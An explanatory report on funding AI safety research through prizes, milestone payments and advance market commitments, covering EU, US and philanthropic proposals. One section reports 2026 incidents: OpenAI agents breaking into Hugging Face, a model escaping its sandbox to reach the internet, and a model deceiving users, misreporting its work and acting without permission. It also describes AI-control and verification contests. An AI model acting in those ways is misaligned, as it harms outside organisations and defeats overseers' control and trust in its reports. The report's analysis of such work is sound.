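# Prizes and milestone payments as public funding for AI safety research

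## What are milestone payments, and why might AI safety research need them?

A milestone payment is a sum that a funder promises in advance and pays when a developer completes one of a planned series of verified steps. Homeowners often pay builders this way, with one instalment when the foundations pass inspection and another when the roof is on. Some economists want governments to fund AI safety research (work on keeping AI systems from causing harm) on similar terms. A government would publish a list of safety goals with a payment for each, and pay only for goals that were met. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse and Valet, 2024) proposed such a scheme for the European Union.

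### Ways to pay for research

Economists who study innovation divide public money for research into push funding and pull funding. Push funding pays for inputs before anyone knows the results. Arnesen and Glennerster's *Market Shaping to Combat Climate Change* counts grants, research tax credits, equity investments and national laboratories as push funding. With pull funding, a funder promises money in advance and pays it only for results.

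The table shows how a town with a pothole problem might use each of the main instruments. The sums are invented.

| Instrument | What the funder offers | The town's version |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (push) | Money for salaries, equipment and other inputs | The council pays a university laboratory for a year's work on road fillers |
| Procurement contract | A price for goods or services from a chosen supplier | The council buys 500 tonnes of ordinary asphalt |
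| Pre-commercial procurement | Fees to several competing suppliers for research services, in phases, before a product exists | The council hires five firms to design a filler, keeps three to make samples and two to test them on a street |
| Inducement prize (pull) | A fixed award, announced before the work, for meeting a stated goal or doing best in a contest | €100,000 to the first team whose patch survives a winter |
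| Milestone payment (pull) | A pre-set sum for each verified step in a planned series | €20,000 when a patch survives one winter, €50,000 for three winters, €150,000 for five |
| Advance market commitment (pull) | A binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product that meets a specification | The council adds €5 to the price of each of the first 10,000 bags of any filler that passes its test |
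| Staged competition | A contest in rounds, where money or entry to the next round depends on results in the last | Ten teams patch a car park, and the best three get €10,000 each to go on to a main road |

These categories overlap. Milestone payments are already common in ordinary procurement, such as when the European Commission buys customised software, an example given by Rehse and Valet. In procurement, the buyer picks a supplier first and then pays it in stages, whereas an open milestone scheme pays whoever reaches the milestone. An advance market commitment needs a product with buyers, so it is an awkward fit for a safety technique that a developer builds into its own model and never sells separately.

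Advocates of pull funding want to keep grants. Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* quotes Snyder and his co-authors as writing that pull funding should supplement direct research support, not replace it.

### Why a developer might spend too little

Public prizes and milestone payments for safety research are worthwhile only if AI companies do less of this research than society needs. The argument that they underinvest rests on two standard market failures.

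One is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Rehse and Valet argue that developers capture much of the value of more capable systems but bear only a fraction of the cost when safety fails. The rest falls on people who read disinformation, victims of attacks that a model made easier, or patients and defendants when hospitals and courts rely on faulty systems.

Suppose a €10 million project would cut the chance of a €1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. It avoids €20 million of expected harm (2% of €1 billion), so society should want it. But suppose the developer would bear only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. Its expected saving is then €4 million, so it turns the project down. To break even, it would have to bear half of the damage. Courts can raise its share, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Lawyers call this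 limit judgment-proofness. For large companies, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats it as most relevant to very large accidents.

The other failure is a spillover, a benefit to firms that did not pay for it. Arnesen and Glennerster list several channels: rivals copy a method directly, learn from its success that the approach is worth trying, hire the people who developed it, or buy from the same suppliers. Take a training method that costs €30 million to discover and would prevent €20 million of harm at each of five developers. Assume this time that courts make every developer pay for all the harm it causes. The discoverer still saves only €20 million after spending €30 million, while the total benefit is €100 million. It could close the gap by charging each of its four rivals €2.5 million, but they won't pay if they can read the method in a paper.

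Fully correcting the first failure would therefore leave the second in place. Arnesen and Glennerster make the same point about climate policy, where a carbon price equal to the full social cost of emissions would address pollution but not research spillovers. When courts are imperfect, the effects of the two failures multiply. For example, a discoverer that pays for only a fifth of the harm it causes gains €4 million from a method worth €100 million to society.

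Economists have estimated large spillovers from research in general. Arnesen and Glennerster cite one estimate that a dollar of American research and development yields between $5 and $20 in domestic social benefits, and another that the socially best level of research is more than twice the observed level. Neither estimate is about AI safety. Both apply as much to research that makes AI more capable as to research that makes it safer, so showing that companies favor capability research over safety research in their budgets requires the externality as well as spillovers.

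### Which safety work pays for itself

The private return differs a great deal from one kind of safety work to another.

Among safety problems, reliability gives firms the strongest commercial incentive. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, and Trout expects the firm that solves this problem to gain a substantial competitive advantage. He notes that, in theory, firms can even spend too much on product safety when they use it to take customers from one another. Insurers have also begun to cover small and medium failures of AI products, which he thinks makes it harder to claim a serious market failure in that area. This is a problem for Rehse and Valet, whose leading example of a safety metric is factual correctness.

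Developers profit less directly from preventing misuse. Someone who uses a model to draft letters gains nothing when it refuses to help a stranger with a cyberattack, and is slightly inconvenienced each time it mistakenly refuses a harmless request. The developer benefits mostly by avoiding scandal, lawsuits and stricter regulation.

Private companies have the least reason to fund basic research on alignment, meaning how to make systems pursue what their developers intend. The costs come early, success is doubtful, and a real advance would probably spread to competitors. Trout argues that competing firms neglect this kind of forward-looking work because catastrophes are too rare and uncertain to give them a reliable commercial reason to prevent one. A catastrophe would also damage the whole industry, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did when the backlash hit American nuclear power as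 a whole. A careful firm can therefore lose its reputation because of a careless one, which meanwhile benefits from the reputation of the rest.

Trout's evidence for neglect is suggestive at best. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research deserved more or much more priority. When the question gave more everyday examples, such as biased decisions, the same share asked for more, but fewer asked for "much more". He infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. These answers are opinions about priorities and don't measure the funding shortfall. He also points to reports of rushed safety evaluations and to OpenAI's closure of its team for long-term alignment. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he states that it did not finance the research.

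### What unsafe behaviour cost OpenAI in 2026

Events since then have complicated the claim of underinvestment. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it then paused some frontier training for two weeks and delayed a larger training run until 28 August. On 20 September, another research model, which should have had no internet access, found a gap and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and tool-using work with its most capable models, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

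In between, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters story of 28 September (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In alignment tests, the model deceived users more than its predecessor had, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

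OpenAI lost weeks of training and a launch because its model behaved unsafely. It cancelled the launch the day before a conference for software developers, whose business it competes for with Anthropic. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and keeping it from becoming lazy when a task gets difficult. A company that weighs this trade-off already has a commercial reason to fund some alignment research. Alignment has also become harder to separate from reliability, because an agent that lies about its work on a customer's long task is a defective product.

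The same events also show where the private incentive is weaker. Paying users would have encountered the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but the break-ins affected outsiders, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Caution can also put a firm at a competitive disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down while OpenAI paused, which could put the two on different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public. A firm can also protect itself from a bad release by cancelling the launch, without funding any research. The security work that OpenAI did during its pauses mainly hardened its own systems.

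### How a real incentive can still be too small

A company may spend visibly and sincerely on safety and still spend too little. Suppose the first €10 million of safety work prevents €100 million of expected harm, and each further €10 million prevents half as much as the one before: €50 million, €25 million, €12.5 million, €6.25 million. Four rounds are worthwhile for society, since the fourth still prevents more harm than it costs. But a developer that bears only 30% of the harm gains €30 million from the first round, €15 million from the second and €7.5 million from the third, so it stops after two, having spent €20 million instead of the €40 million that would be best for society.

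More generally, if a round of work costs *c* and the developer bears a share *s* of the harm, the developer will skip any round that avoids more than *c* but less than *c*/*s* in harm. This gap shrinks as *s* rises. In this example, a developer that bore more than 80% of the harm would pay for all four rounds itself, so public money for them would not fund any additional work.

The argument then depends on the size of *s* and on how much of the benefit goes to rivals. Rehse and Valet say that developers bear "only a fraction" of the costs but don't estimate it, and Trout's argument is also qualitative. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing what outsiders and the developer lost in known incidents, and by tracing how quickly rivals adopt a published safety method and whether they pay for it. A change in liability rules would provide the strongest evidence. Trout cites studies of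 environmental liability in which firms took less care when bankruptcy capped what they could lose, and in which compulsory insurance improved outcomes. If AI developers sharply raised their spending on alignment after a change that made them bear more of the losses, their old share was too low. If they barely raised it, either their share was already high or there was nothing useful to spend more on.

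### When pull funding tends to work

A gap between private and social returns justifies some public action, but a grant might fill it as well as a prize. The Market Shaping Accelerator, a research group that Snyder co-directs, recommends pull funding in its *Market Shaping Resources* when the funder knows what innovation it needs but not who is best placed to develop it or how.

The first requirement is a clear goal, because the funder has to write it down before the work starts. For advance market commitments, the Center for Global Development adds that developers should already have the technical capacity to build the product and lack only the financial returns. AI safety may not meet this condition, since Rehse and Valet themselves think it needs one or more technological breakthroughs.

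Pull funding has an advantage when nobody knows which method will work, because a funder who pays for results doesn't have to choose a method in advance. It also helps when the funder doesn't know who is most likely to succeed, because applicants know more about their own prospects than officials do. Arnesen and Glennerster imagine a government with $500 million for experimental low-carbon cement plants. If it offers grants, every applicant will exaggerate, and officials cannot tell good projects from bad. If it pays only for success, firms with poor prospects will stay away. However, Sayed and Snyder show that this way of sorting firms lets them collect more than they needed, both because their costs are low and because their chances of success are good.

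The last condition is that the funder can check success. Arnesen and Glennerster describe a cement that meets every written criterion for a prize but sets too slowly for any builder to use. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, says mathematical proofs are far easier to check than to find, while policy ideas are harder to judge than to come up with. He thinks hardware for verifying how computing power is used could meet this condition, because engineers can specify what they need in detail. He doubts that anyone can yet describe a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, precisely enough to write the terms of a technical prize. If he is right, pull funding is hardest to use for the safety work that companies have the least reason to pay for themselves.

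## What has been proposed, and who could run it?

Rehse and Valet wrote their proposal with Johannes Walter, a colleague at the economic research institute ZEW in Mannheim, and published it in December 2024. Under their programme, the first developer whose model reached a goal would collect the money for it, and everyone else could still compete for the next goal.

### How the ZEW programme would work

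One round would go roughly like this:

1. A board of experts advises the EU on the milestone, the tests and the reward.
2. The EU signals that it will commit significant funding and invites developers to register. Only registered developers can win the next reward.
3. The EU asks a random sample of them what reward they would need, and uses the answers to set the sum.
4. Developers work towards the milestone by whatever method they like, at their own expense.
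5. Testers try to make the competing models misbehave and also check how useful they are. The first model to meet both requirements wins.
6. The EU repeats the survey to set the reward for the next, more ambitious milestone.

Suppose the EU measured safety by factual correctness. The first milestone might be a model that gets at most 5 facts in 100 wrong, and the second, with a larger payment, a model that gets at most 1 in 100 wrong (these numbers are invented). Each milestone would also need a minimum level of usefulness, or performance floor, because a model that never answers makes no mistakes.

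The idea of paying in steps comes from the way AI companies raise money. Developers found that a model's performance improves fairly predictably as they add training data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), a pattern known as scaling laws, so investors could estimate what the next round of spending would buy. Rehse and Valet hope that milestone payments will lead developers to a similarly predictable path for safety, but they offer no evidence that such a path exists, and milestone payments can't create one. If safety research advances in jumps, the EU might pay nothing for years and then owe several rewards at once.

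The brief names no budget. It describes each milestone as "access to a model with a certain level of safety" and says the main aim is to give the EU access to safe generative AI, but it doesn't define access. A developer would give up very little if it only had to sell its model in Europe, but it would want a much larger reward if it had to hand over the model itself. It is also slightly unclear who gets paid. The brief promises the money to the first developer to reach a milestone, while ZEW's press release, *Safe Generative AI*, promises it to "the developers whose models reach a milestone", which could mean several winners.

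### Why the authors wanted rewards as well as rules

Rehse and Valet argue that a government can push developers towards safer AI through bans, taxes or rewards. A ban on unsafe systems gives the first firm to meet the safety standard a market to itself. Liability works like a tax, because a firm that expects to pay damages will spend money to avoid them. Rewards pay for safety innovation more directly.

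In their account, the EU had relied mostly on bans and "taxes". The AI Act forbids some uses of AI and imposes documentation and testing duties that make it easier to hold producers liable. An updated Product Liability Directive and a proposed AI Liability Directive added to the "tax". EU money went towards building and using AI. AI Factories offered computing power, and GenAI4EU promoted productive uses. Regulatory sandboxes let firms test their systems but paid nothing for safer ones. The EU had also run a contest for AI start-ups, the Large AI Grand Challenge, but according to the paper, none of the companies it funded said they wanted to make fundamental progress on safety.

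Rehse and Valet want to use rewards alongside bans and liability. They think a mixture is sensible while nobody knows how large the harms are, since one tool may work where another fails. By their own reasoning, though, bans and liability also encourage safety research, so a lack of rewards is a problem only if those two are too weak. Liability has since become weaker, because the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive. That leaves developers bearing less of the harm than Rehse and Valet had reason to expect.

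### Conditions that could shrink the race

The programme would be open to firms, universities and other institutions. Rehse and Valet mention that the EU could also require participants to be based in the EU and to release their models as open source. They say the EU should add secondary aims only if these leave the incentives unchanged, but both requirements seem to change them.

A residence rule would exclude most of the leading developers. The authors say the EU has "very few serious contenders" in generative AI, yet they want rewards large enough for a critical mass of developers to compete seriously. If only two or three European firms could reach a milestone, there would be little competition, and a firm that expected to win anyway could take its time. The rule is politically attractive because European taxpayers may not want to send hundreds of millions of euros to American companies.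 The authors also hope the programme will help European firms gain an advantage in safety.

An open-source rule would deal with the spillover problem, since rivals could copy the winning method for free and the public would already have paid for it. But a company that makes its money from a secret model would lose far more by publishing that model than it could win from a modest reward. The EU could avoid much of this loss by asking winners to publish only the safety technique. The technique would still spread, which is Rehse and Valet's reason for the condition.

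### What later proposals would pay for

Most of the 2026 proposals have a different target and a different payer. Delaney, writing in July, suggests funding from philanthropists who have made fortunes from AI. His preferred target is compute verification, technology that lets one party check how another is using its AI chips. A funder could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run finished models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for retrofitting data centres in this way. Such a promise, known as an advance market commitment, would suit these devices because developers could sell them separately. Alternatively, the funder could offer a prize for a working prototype that meets a given cost and quality.

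For alignment, Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that a funder would pay only if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed, with high certainty, that someone had solved the problem. He thinks a single final prize would suit alignment poorly because he expects many smaller improvements along the way. Annual awards for the best papers would recognise those improvements but take a lot of expert judges' time. He suggests that funders might limit these awards to people outside the leading AI companies, because cash would motivate them more than it would the companies' employees.

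His idea for AI control is closer to ZEW's. AI control means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Contestants would build a supervisor from a weak model to catch the malicious actions of a stronger model that researchers had deliberately made untrustworthy. The rules would set a minimum reliability and a maximum computing budget but leave the method open. The contest would pay for a measurable result on a problem close to alignment, though it would not show that alignment is solved.

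Delaney also gives financial reasons for philanthropists to prefer prizes. A funder whose investments are growing fast can keep the money invested until someone wins, which he thinks could easily more than double its value compared with a grant today. A reader of his post objected that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the researcher does. If both can double their money in a year, a researcher values $2 million next year no more than $1 million now, so the funder has to promise twice as much and gains nothing by waiting. The objection seems right for a company with access to the same investments as the funder. An academic team may lack that access, but it is also less able to pay for years of work before it wins.

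Another reader suggested dropping written goals. Juries would instead award $10 million at a time to whoever had done most to make things go well in a particular year. They would judge each of ten years once a year for the following decade, for a total of $1 billion in prizes. This would allow for work whose value becomes clear only later, but it would give researchers little guidance, since they would have to guess the opinions of juries that a funder might not appoint for another decade.

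The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also chose verification. Its 2026 recommendations on managing AI systems that carry out AI research propose a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to develop verification technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, would lead the consortium with industry and head its prize competitions. Philanthropists would provide most of the prize money. IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification.

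IFP proposes two sizes of competition. The small ones would pay anyone who solved a precisely stated problem, such as working out from a data centre's power use whether it is training a model. Detecting training this way may be easy if nobody is hiding anything, so IFP wants the prizes to reward methods that also withstand tampering. As a precedent, it cites the industry-funded ZPrize contests, which paid out more than $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs, with average speed gains ranging from 2.3 to 11.3 times.

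The large competition would give each of a few selected teams a research budget and a small cluster of AI chips. The teams would sign mock agreements, for instance to run models but not train new ones. A team would win money by breaking an agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had broken one. Paying teams to cheat undetected is a clever way to deal with an incomplete specification, because contestants would look for loopholes that the organisers had missed. The contest would also be expensive. A state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal prototyping cluster tens of millions, so IFP combines the prizes with money and equipment up front. IFP concedes that no mock contest could match the efforts of a hostile state.

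IFP also recommends advance purchase commitments, but for broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, which it wants the government's biomedical research agency to support. For verification, it proposes prizes, grants and direct research programmes.

The most neglected safety work tends to be the hardest to specify, but verification is a partial exception. IFP thinks the technology is too far from commercial use for companies to develop it on their own, yet engineers can describe much of what it should do. Verification would help companies or governments keep agreements about AI but wouldn't make any model safer by itself, so its value depends on whether they want to make such agreements.

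Philanthropists could also spend AI wealth on prizes unrelated to AI. The Center for Global Development expects the AI boom to add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to philanthropy over the next few years. Its article lists pull mechanisms worth $10 billion to $12 billion that the Market Shaping Accelerator has designed and that still need funders. The largest would pay $4.7 billion to $6.4 billion for a universal COVID-19 vaccine and about $3.5 billion for broad-spectrum antivirals, while the smallest would pay about $12 million for sensors that check drinking water. None concerns AI safety, but the list reflects the team's work on health, development and climate, so this is little evidence of whether AI safety prizes would work. A philanthropist who wanted an AI safety prize would, however, have to pay for its design first. Some advocates suggest spending a few million dollars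 on contests for ideas and on expert valuations before anyone commits billions.

Funders have set up only a handful of advance market commitments (AMCs) since 2009. CGD attributes this to their cost, the time it takes to design them and the shortage of institutions that can run them. It also proposes a permanent "AMC bank" that would write standard contracts, hold the money, arrange independent tests and pay the winners. AI companies might trust such a body more than a promise from a single donor or government.

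### The AI Grand Challenges Act

The main bill on the subject in the US Congress, the Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, would give the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, a year to set up a programme of prizes for AI research. The agency would publish a precise problem, a target and a method of checking success for each prize, and could run a competition in several stages. Each winner would receive at least $1 million.

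Safety is a small part of the bill. The bill lists 16 categories of challenges, from agriculture to quantum computing, and the last covers problems of AI itself, such as safety, robustness, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), transparency, privacy and bias. NSF could choose challenges from any one or more of them, so it could obey the law without ever offering a safety prize. The only subject for which the bill requires a prize is the use of AI against cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner.

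The bill also sets aside no new money. NSF could ask other agencies, states, companies and charities to contribute, or use its existing budget. Federal agencies already have the power to offer prizes, so the bill's main effect would be to require NSF to use that power.

FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes* reported that Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte reintroduced the bipartisan bill in February 2026, after a 2024 version failed to advance in either chamber. The House version was still with the Science committee on 1 September 2026, according to *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site PolicySoup. In early June, PolicySoup listed the Senate version as referred to the Commerce committee, with no further activity.

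| Proposal | What it would pay for | Who would pay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehse and Valet | Generative AI models that reach safety and performance milestones | The EU | Not stated |
| Delaney | Mainly compute verification, possibly AI control | Philanthropists | Not stated for verification; perhaps billions for a grand alignment prize |
| IFP | Compute verification | Mainly philanthropists, possibly federal agencies | Not stated |
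| CGD | Vaccines, drugs, diagnostics and climate technology | Philanthropists and governments | $10–12 billion |
| U.S. Senate bill | AI research in 16 categories, one of which includes safety | NSF and outside contributors | At least $1 million per winner |

### What American law already allows

An American agency could offer an AI safety prize without waiting for Congress to pass the bill. Since 2011, section 3719 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Prize competitions*, has let the head of any federal agency offer prizes for innovation that could advance the agency's mission. The agency's head must approve any prize above $1 million. For a prize above $50 million, the agency must also notify two congressional committees and wait 30 days.

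The rule that most affects a milestone scheme is that an agency can't announce a prize until Congress has appropriated the full amount or another funder has committed it in writing. This makes the promise more believable, because a developer that spends three years on a problem doesn't depend on a later Congress to find the money. But five milestones at $100 million each would tie up $500 million before anyone had started work, and much of it might sit unused for years. The agency could instead announce one milestone at a time and set aside $100 million for each, but developers would then have no guarantee of the later payments, which might be their reason for starting at all. ZEW's plan to set each reward after someone has reached the previous milestone would fit the American rule but have the same weakness.

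Other provisions would limit who can take part. Companies must be incorporated in the United States and have their primary place of business there, and individuals must be citizens or permanent residents. The government can't acquire rights in a contestant's invention without written consent, so an agency that wanted an open-source condition would probably need contestants' written agreement. Judges may come from the private sector, but they can't work for a contestant or have a financial interest in one. In AI this could exclude many well-qualified people, because they work for or own shares in companies that might enter.

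The agency doesn't have to run the contest itself. IFP relies on this when it suggests that a nonprofit could run verification prizes, but it quotes an older version of the law. A 2017 amendment also allows for-profit companies and state and local governments to run an agency's contest.

Some agencies can also use a contract called an other transaction agreement, which falls outside the usual procurement rules. This makes it easier to work with firms that don't normally sell to the government. The two sides can agree on a series of milestones with a payment for each. The agency chooses its partners at the start, so it loses the chance that an unknown team will win, but it can support a developer through several years of costly work. An agency can also combine the two tools, using a prize to find promising teams and then an agreement to develop what they made.

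### Small prizes and little experience with AI safety

Federal agencies have offered many prizes under these powers, but most were small. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted 814 competitions between 2010 and 2020, with awards totalling about $243 million, or roughly $300,000 per competition. Federal spending on research and development was $1.3 trillion over the same period. A small prize can be enough for a small task. In 2020, one agency offered $20,000 for software to check licence agreements for unfavourable terms and got three solutions it could license. An AI developer that has to train a large model would need much more.

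Prizes for AI and cybersecurity grew from 17 worth $5.8 million in 2020 to 27 worth about $36 million in 2024, according to CSET. The Department of Defense ran 19 of the 27 and accounted for 91% of the money. CSET compiled the 2024 figures by reviewing all 129 federal competitions from that year and counting those that mentioned AI or cyber, or that involved developing algorithms, models or automated decisions.

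This method groups the safety of AI systems with ordinary cybersecurity and every use of AI, and CSET gives no separate figure for AI safety. The $36 million is therefore roughly the most the federal government could have offered in AI safety prizes in 2024, and the real amount was probably far smaller. Among the winners CSET describes, the closest to AI safety is a company that protects the data people enter into language models. Another winner used a language model to impersonate potential victims and draw out hackers' methods, which uses AI for security but doesn't make the model itself safer.

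The agencies that the new proposals would put in charge also have little recent experience running prizes. NSF, which would run the AI Grand Challenges programme, isn't among the prize sponsors CSET lists for 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, sponsored one competition worth $17,500. The Department of Defense has the experience and the budget, but its interest in AI safety is narrower than the public's, and foreign or academic researchers may be less willing to work with it.

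### Who could run it in Europe

The EU can award prizes under its own budget rules. Article 206 of its 2018 *Financial Regulation*, which governs how the EU spends its budget, allows prizes only after a contest and forbids linking the amount to the winner's costs. A contest for a prize of €1 million or more must appear in the decision that finances the programme, and the European Parliament and the Council must be informed first. The 2024 revision of the regulation kept separate rules for prizes and, according to the EU's *Prize* glossary entry, defines a prize as a reward that follows a contest. ZEW's race to a published goal would fit that definition fairly well.

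The 2018 regulation also lets the EU give a grant as "financing not linked to costs" (EU 2018). The EU selects a recipient and pays it for meeting agreed conditions or results, without asking for receipts. It could fund a staged programme for a few chosen laboratories this way. Like an American other transaction agreement, this would give up the open contest in return for a closer relationship with the developers.

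Rehse and Valet name two possible hosts: the European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds risky new technologies for the EU, and the Joint European Disruptive Initiative. Both try to imitate DARPA, the American defence research agency known for its technology contests, as do some national bodies such as Germany's SPRIND, which runs staged competitions. Rehse and Valet say only that one of these "might be a good match", and they name no EU body that had agreed to run or fund the programme. The EIC would have the clearest route to EU money, but they list it among the programmes that fund AI without focusing on making generative AI safe, so it would have to change its priorities.

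## How does a promised payment change a firm's decision to invest?

A firm invests in a project when it expects to earn more than it spends. A promised payment adds to the expected earnings. The payment needed to persuade the firm to invest depends on how likely the research is to work, how likely buyers are to want the result, and how much the firm trusts the government to pay.

Suppose a firm could develop a monitor that catches AI agents when they exceed their permissions, and sell it to companies that use agents. The research costs €40 million and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, there is a 40% chance that buyers will spend €100 million in total. Otherwise the firm sells nothing. For simplicity, assume the firm will invest as long as its expected revenue covers the cost. Here the expected revenue is €20 million (50% of 40% of €100 million), so the firm would lose €20 million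 on average and turns the project down.

### Three promises that cost the same

The government could offer to pay a €40 million prize if the monitor works. A 50% chance of winning it is worth €20 million, which exactly covers the expected loss.

The government could instead offer a purchase guarantee, promising to buy enough of the monitor to bring the firm's revenue up to €66.7 million if no other buyers appear. There is a 30% chance that the monitor works but finds no buyers, so this promise also costs the government €20 million on average and lets the firm break even. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Market Shaping* describes a real arrangement like this for existing products, in which buyers promise to purchase a minimum quantity and the Gates Foundation guarantees to pay for any shortfall.

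A third option is to subsidise sales, as an advance market commitment does. If the government matched every euro that buyers spent, it would pay €100 million in the 20% of cases where the monitor works and buyers purchase it, which is again €20 million on average.

| Promise | Firm's income if the monitor works and buyers come | Firm's income if it works and nobody buys | Government's average cost |
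|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100m | €0 | €0 |
| Prize of €40m | €140m | €40m | €20m |
| Purchase guarantee up to €66.7m | €100m | €66.7m | €20m |
| Subsidy that matches sales | €200m | €0 | €20m |

Without any promise, the firm's income after a success depends heavily on whether buyers come, with a gap of €100 million between the good case and the bad one. The prize leaves that gap exactly as it was. It compensates the firm for demand uncertainty, whereas the guarantee removes two-thirds of the uncertainty by cutting the gap to €33.3 million. The subsidy doubles the gap. (A real subsidy might also attract buyers by lowering the price, which this example leaves out.)

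A firm that cares only about its average payoff would value all three equally, but its bank would not. Suppose the bank wants to be repaid after any success, whether or not buyers come. Since the research fails half the time, the bank needs €2 back after a success for every €1 it lends. It could safely lend €20 million against the prize and €33.3 million against the guarantee, but nothing against the subsidy.

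The guarantee also works better than the prize when the firm is more pessimistic about demand than the government is. If the firm put the chance of buyers at 20% instead of 40%, the prize would have to rise by half, to €60 million, while the guarantee would have to rise only from €66.7 million to €75 million.

### Do milestone payments reduce demand uncertainty?

Rehse and Valet list reduced demand uncertainty as the first advantage of pull mechanisms, which they say signal "clear market demand for safety innovations". Demand uncertainty is a real obstacle. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Clean Energy Demand Side Support Guide* (2024), companies and investors find it hard to gauge demand for a product that nobody has made or sold yet. But the ZEW payments are prizes, and in the example a prize doesn't make any company more likely to buy the monitor.

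DFID's *Advance Market Commitments for low-carbon development* (2009), a report for Britain's international development ministry, defines advance market commitments as temporary measures that make revenue both more lucrative and more certain. These are two separate effects, which the ZEW claim combines. A prize makes success more lucrative, but it makes revenue more certain only in that part of the income no longer depends on customers.

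A large enough prize may be all the firm needs. With €80 million on offer, the firm would break even without a single buyer, so it could start work without knowing whether anyone wanted the monitor. The government would pay €40 million on average, twice as much as before, and any sales would be profit for the firm.

The claim would be stronger if the contest itself changed customers' behaviour. A hospital that can't judge an AI system's safety might trust one that had passed a demanding public test. If the test raised the chance of finding buyers from 40% to 60%, the firm would need a prize of only €20 million. The programme is meant to give the EU access to safe AI, so the EU might also become a customer. In that case, it could assure firms of a buyer directly by guaranteeing purchases.

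### Why a guarantee may still be the wrong choice

When a guarantee protects investors from demand risk, either taxpayers or existing consumers must carry that risk, as DFID notes. If the true chance of finding buyers were 20%, then on average the guarantee in the example would cost the government €26.7 million, while the €40 million prize would still cost €20 million.

The guarantee also weakens the firm's reason to look for customers. A buyer who offered €30 million would add nothing to the firm's income, because the government would pay €30 million less. The government pays most when nobody wants the product, which may mean the product is no good.

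In *Incentivizing Innovation*, Kremer and Williams (2010) make the opposite recommendation for products meant for widespread use. They argue that prizes have typically produced demonstrations, and that funders could tie rewards to a market test, as advance market commitments do. A subsidy on sales applies such a test, since it pays nothing for a monitor that nobody buys, but it leaves the firm with all the risk of low demand. A funder therefore has to choose how much to protect the firm from a lack of buyers and how much to rely on buyers to judge the product.

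A government would struggle to guarantee revenue for safety work that developers don't sell separately. If a developer trains its own model to be more honest, for example, nobody can say how much of the model's revenue comes from the honesty. A prize needs only a test of the model, which is a good reason for ZEW to use prizes, even though they do less to reduce demand uncertainty.

### The risk that the research fails

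None of these promises protects the firm from technical risk. In the example, it loses its €40 million half the time, whatever the government has offered for success. Greater technical risk also requires a much larger prize. If the chance of success fell from 50% to 25%, the prize would have to rise from €40 million to €120 million. The firm would need a bigger reward to make up for more frequent failures, as well as compensation for sales it was less likely to make.

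Rehse and Valet see an advantage in firms carrying this risk, because firms know their own capabilities best. They also write in the brief that milestone contracts reduce development risk by guaranteeing revenue on completion. These statements are consistent only if "development risk" means the risk of succeeding and then earning too little. A firm that never reaches the milestone gets no guaranteed revenue, and under the ZEW rules neither does a firm that reaches it second.

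With a grant, the government would share the risk of failure. If the firm in the example received €20 million up front, it would also break even on average, but it would lose €20 million instead of €40 million if the research failed. The government's average cost would be the same, but it would pay for failures as well as successes.

### What a firm saves by working in stages

So far the firm has had to spend the full €40 million before learning whether its approach works. Suppose instead that a €10 million trial would reveal the answer and that completing the monitor would then cost €30 million. The firm can stop after a bad trial, so it spends the €30 million only half the time, and its expected cost is €10 million plus half of €30 million, or €25 million. Sayed and Snyder (2026), in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, use the same method for clinical trials, multiplying the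 cost of the second phase by the chance of reaching it. Expected revenue is still €20 million, so a 50% chance of a €10 million payment is enough to close the €5 million gap.

Running the cheap trial first, as any sensible firm would, reduces the payment needed from €40 million to €10 million without any action by the government. The saving comes from learning early whether the project will work, and it shrinks as the trial becomes more expensive. If the trial accounted for €20 million of the project's €40 million cost, the firm would need a payment of €20 million. If the firm found out only at the very end, it would need €40 million again.

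A government that ignored this would overpay. For a project with a €40 million budget and a 50% chance of success, it might offer a €40 million prize when €10 million would be enough. Milestone payments are worthwhile only if they lead the firm to do more than it would by itself.

An interim payment can give a firm the cash to finish a project. Suppose a small firm has €30 million and no way to borrow. It spends €10 million on a successful trial, which leaves €20 million for a second stage that costs €30 million. A €10 million government payment after the trial would let the firm finish, but if the same payment were due only at the end, the firm would run out of money first. Sayed and Snyder note that pull payments may shut out firms without up-front cash. Interim payments ease this problem but don't solve it, because the firm still has to pay for the first stage.

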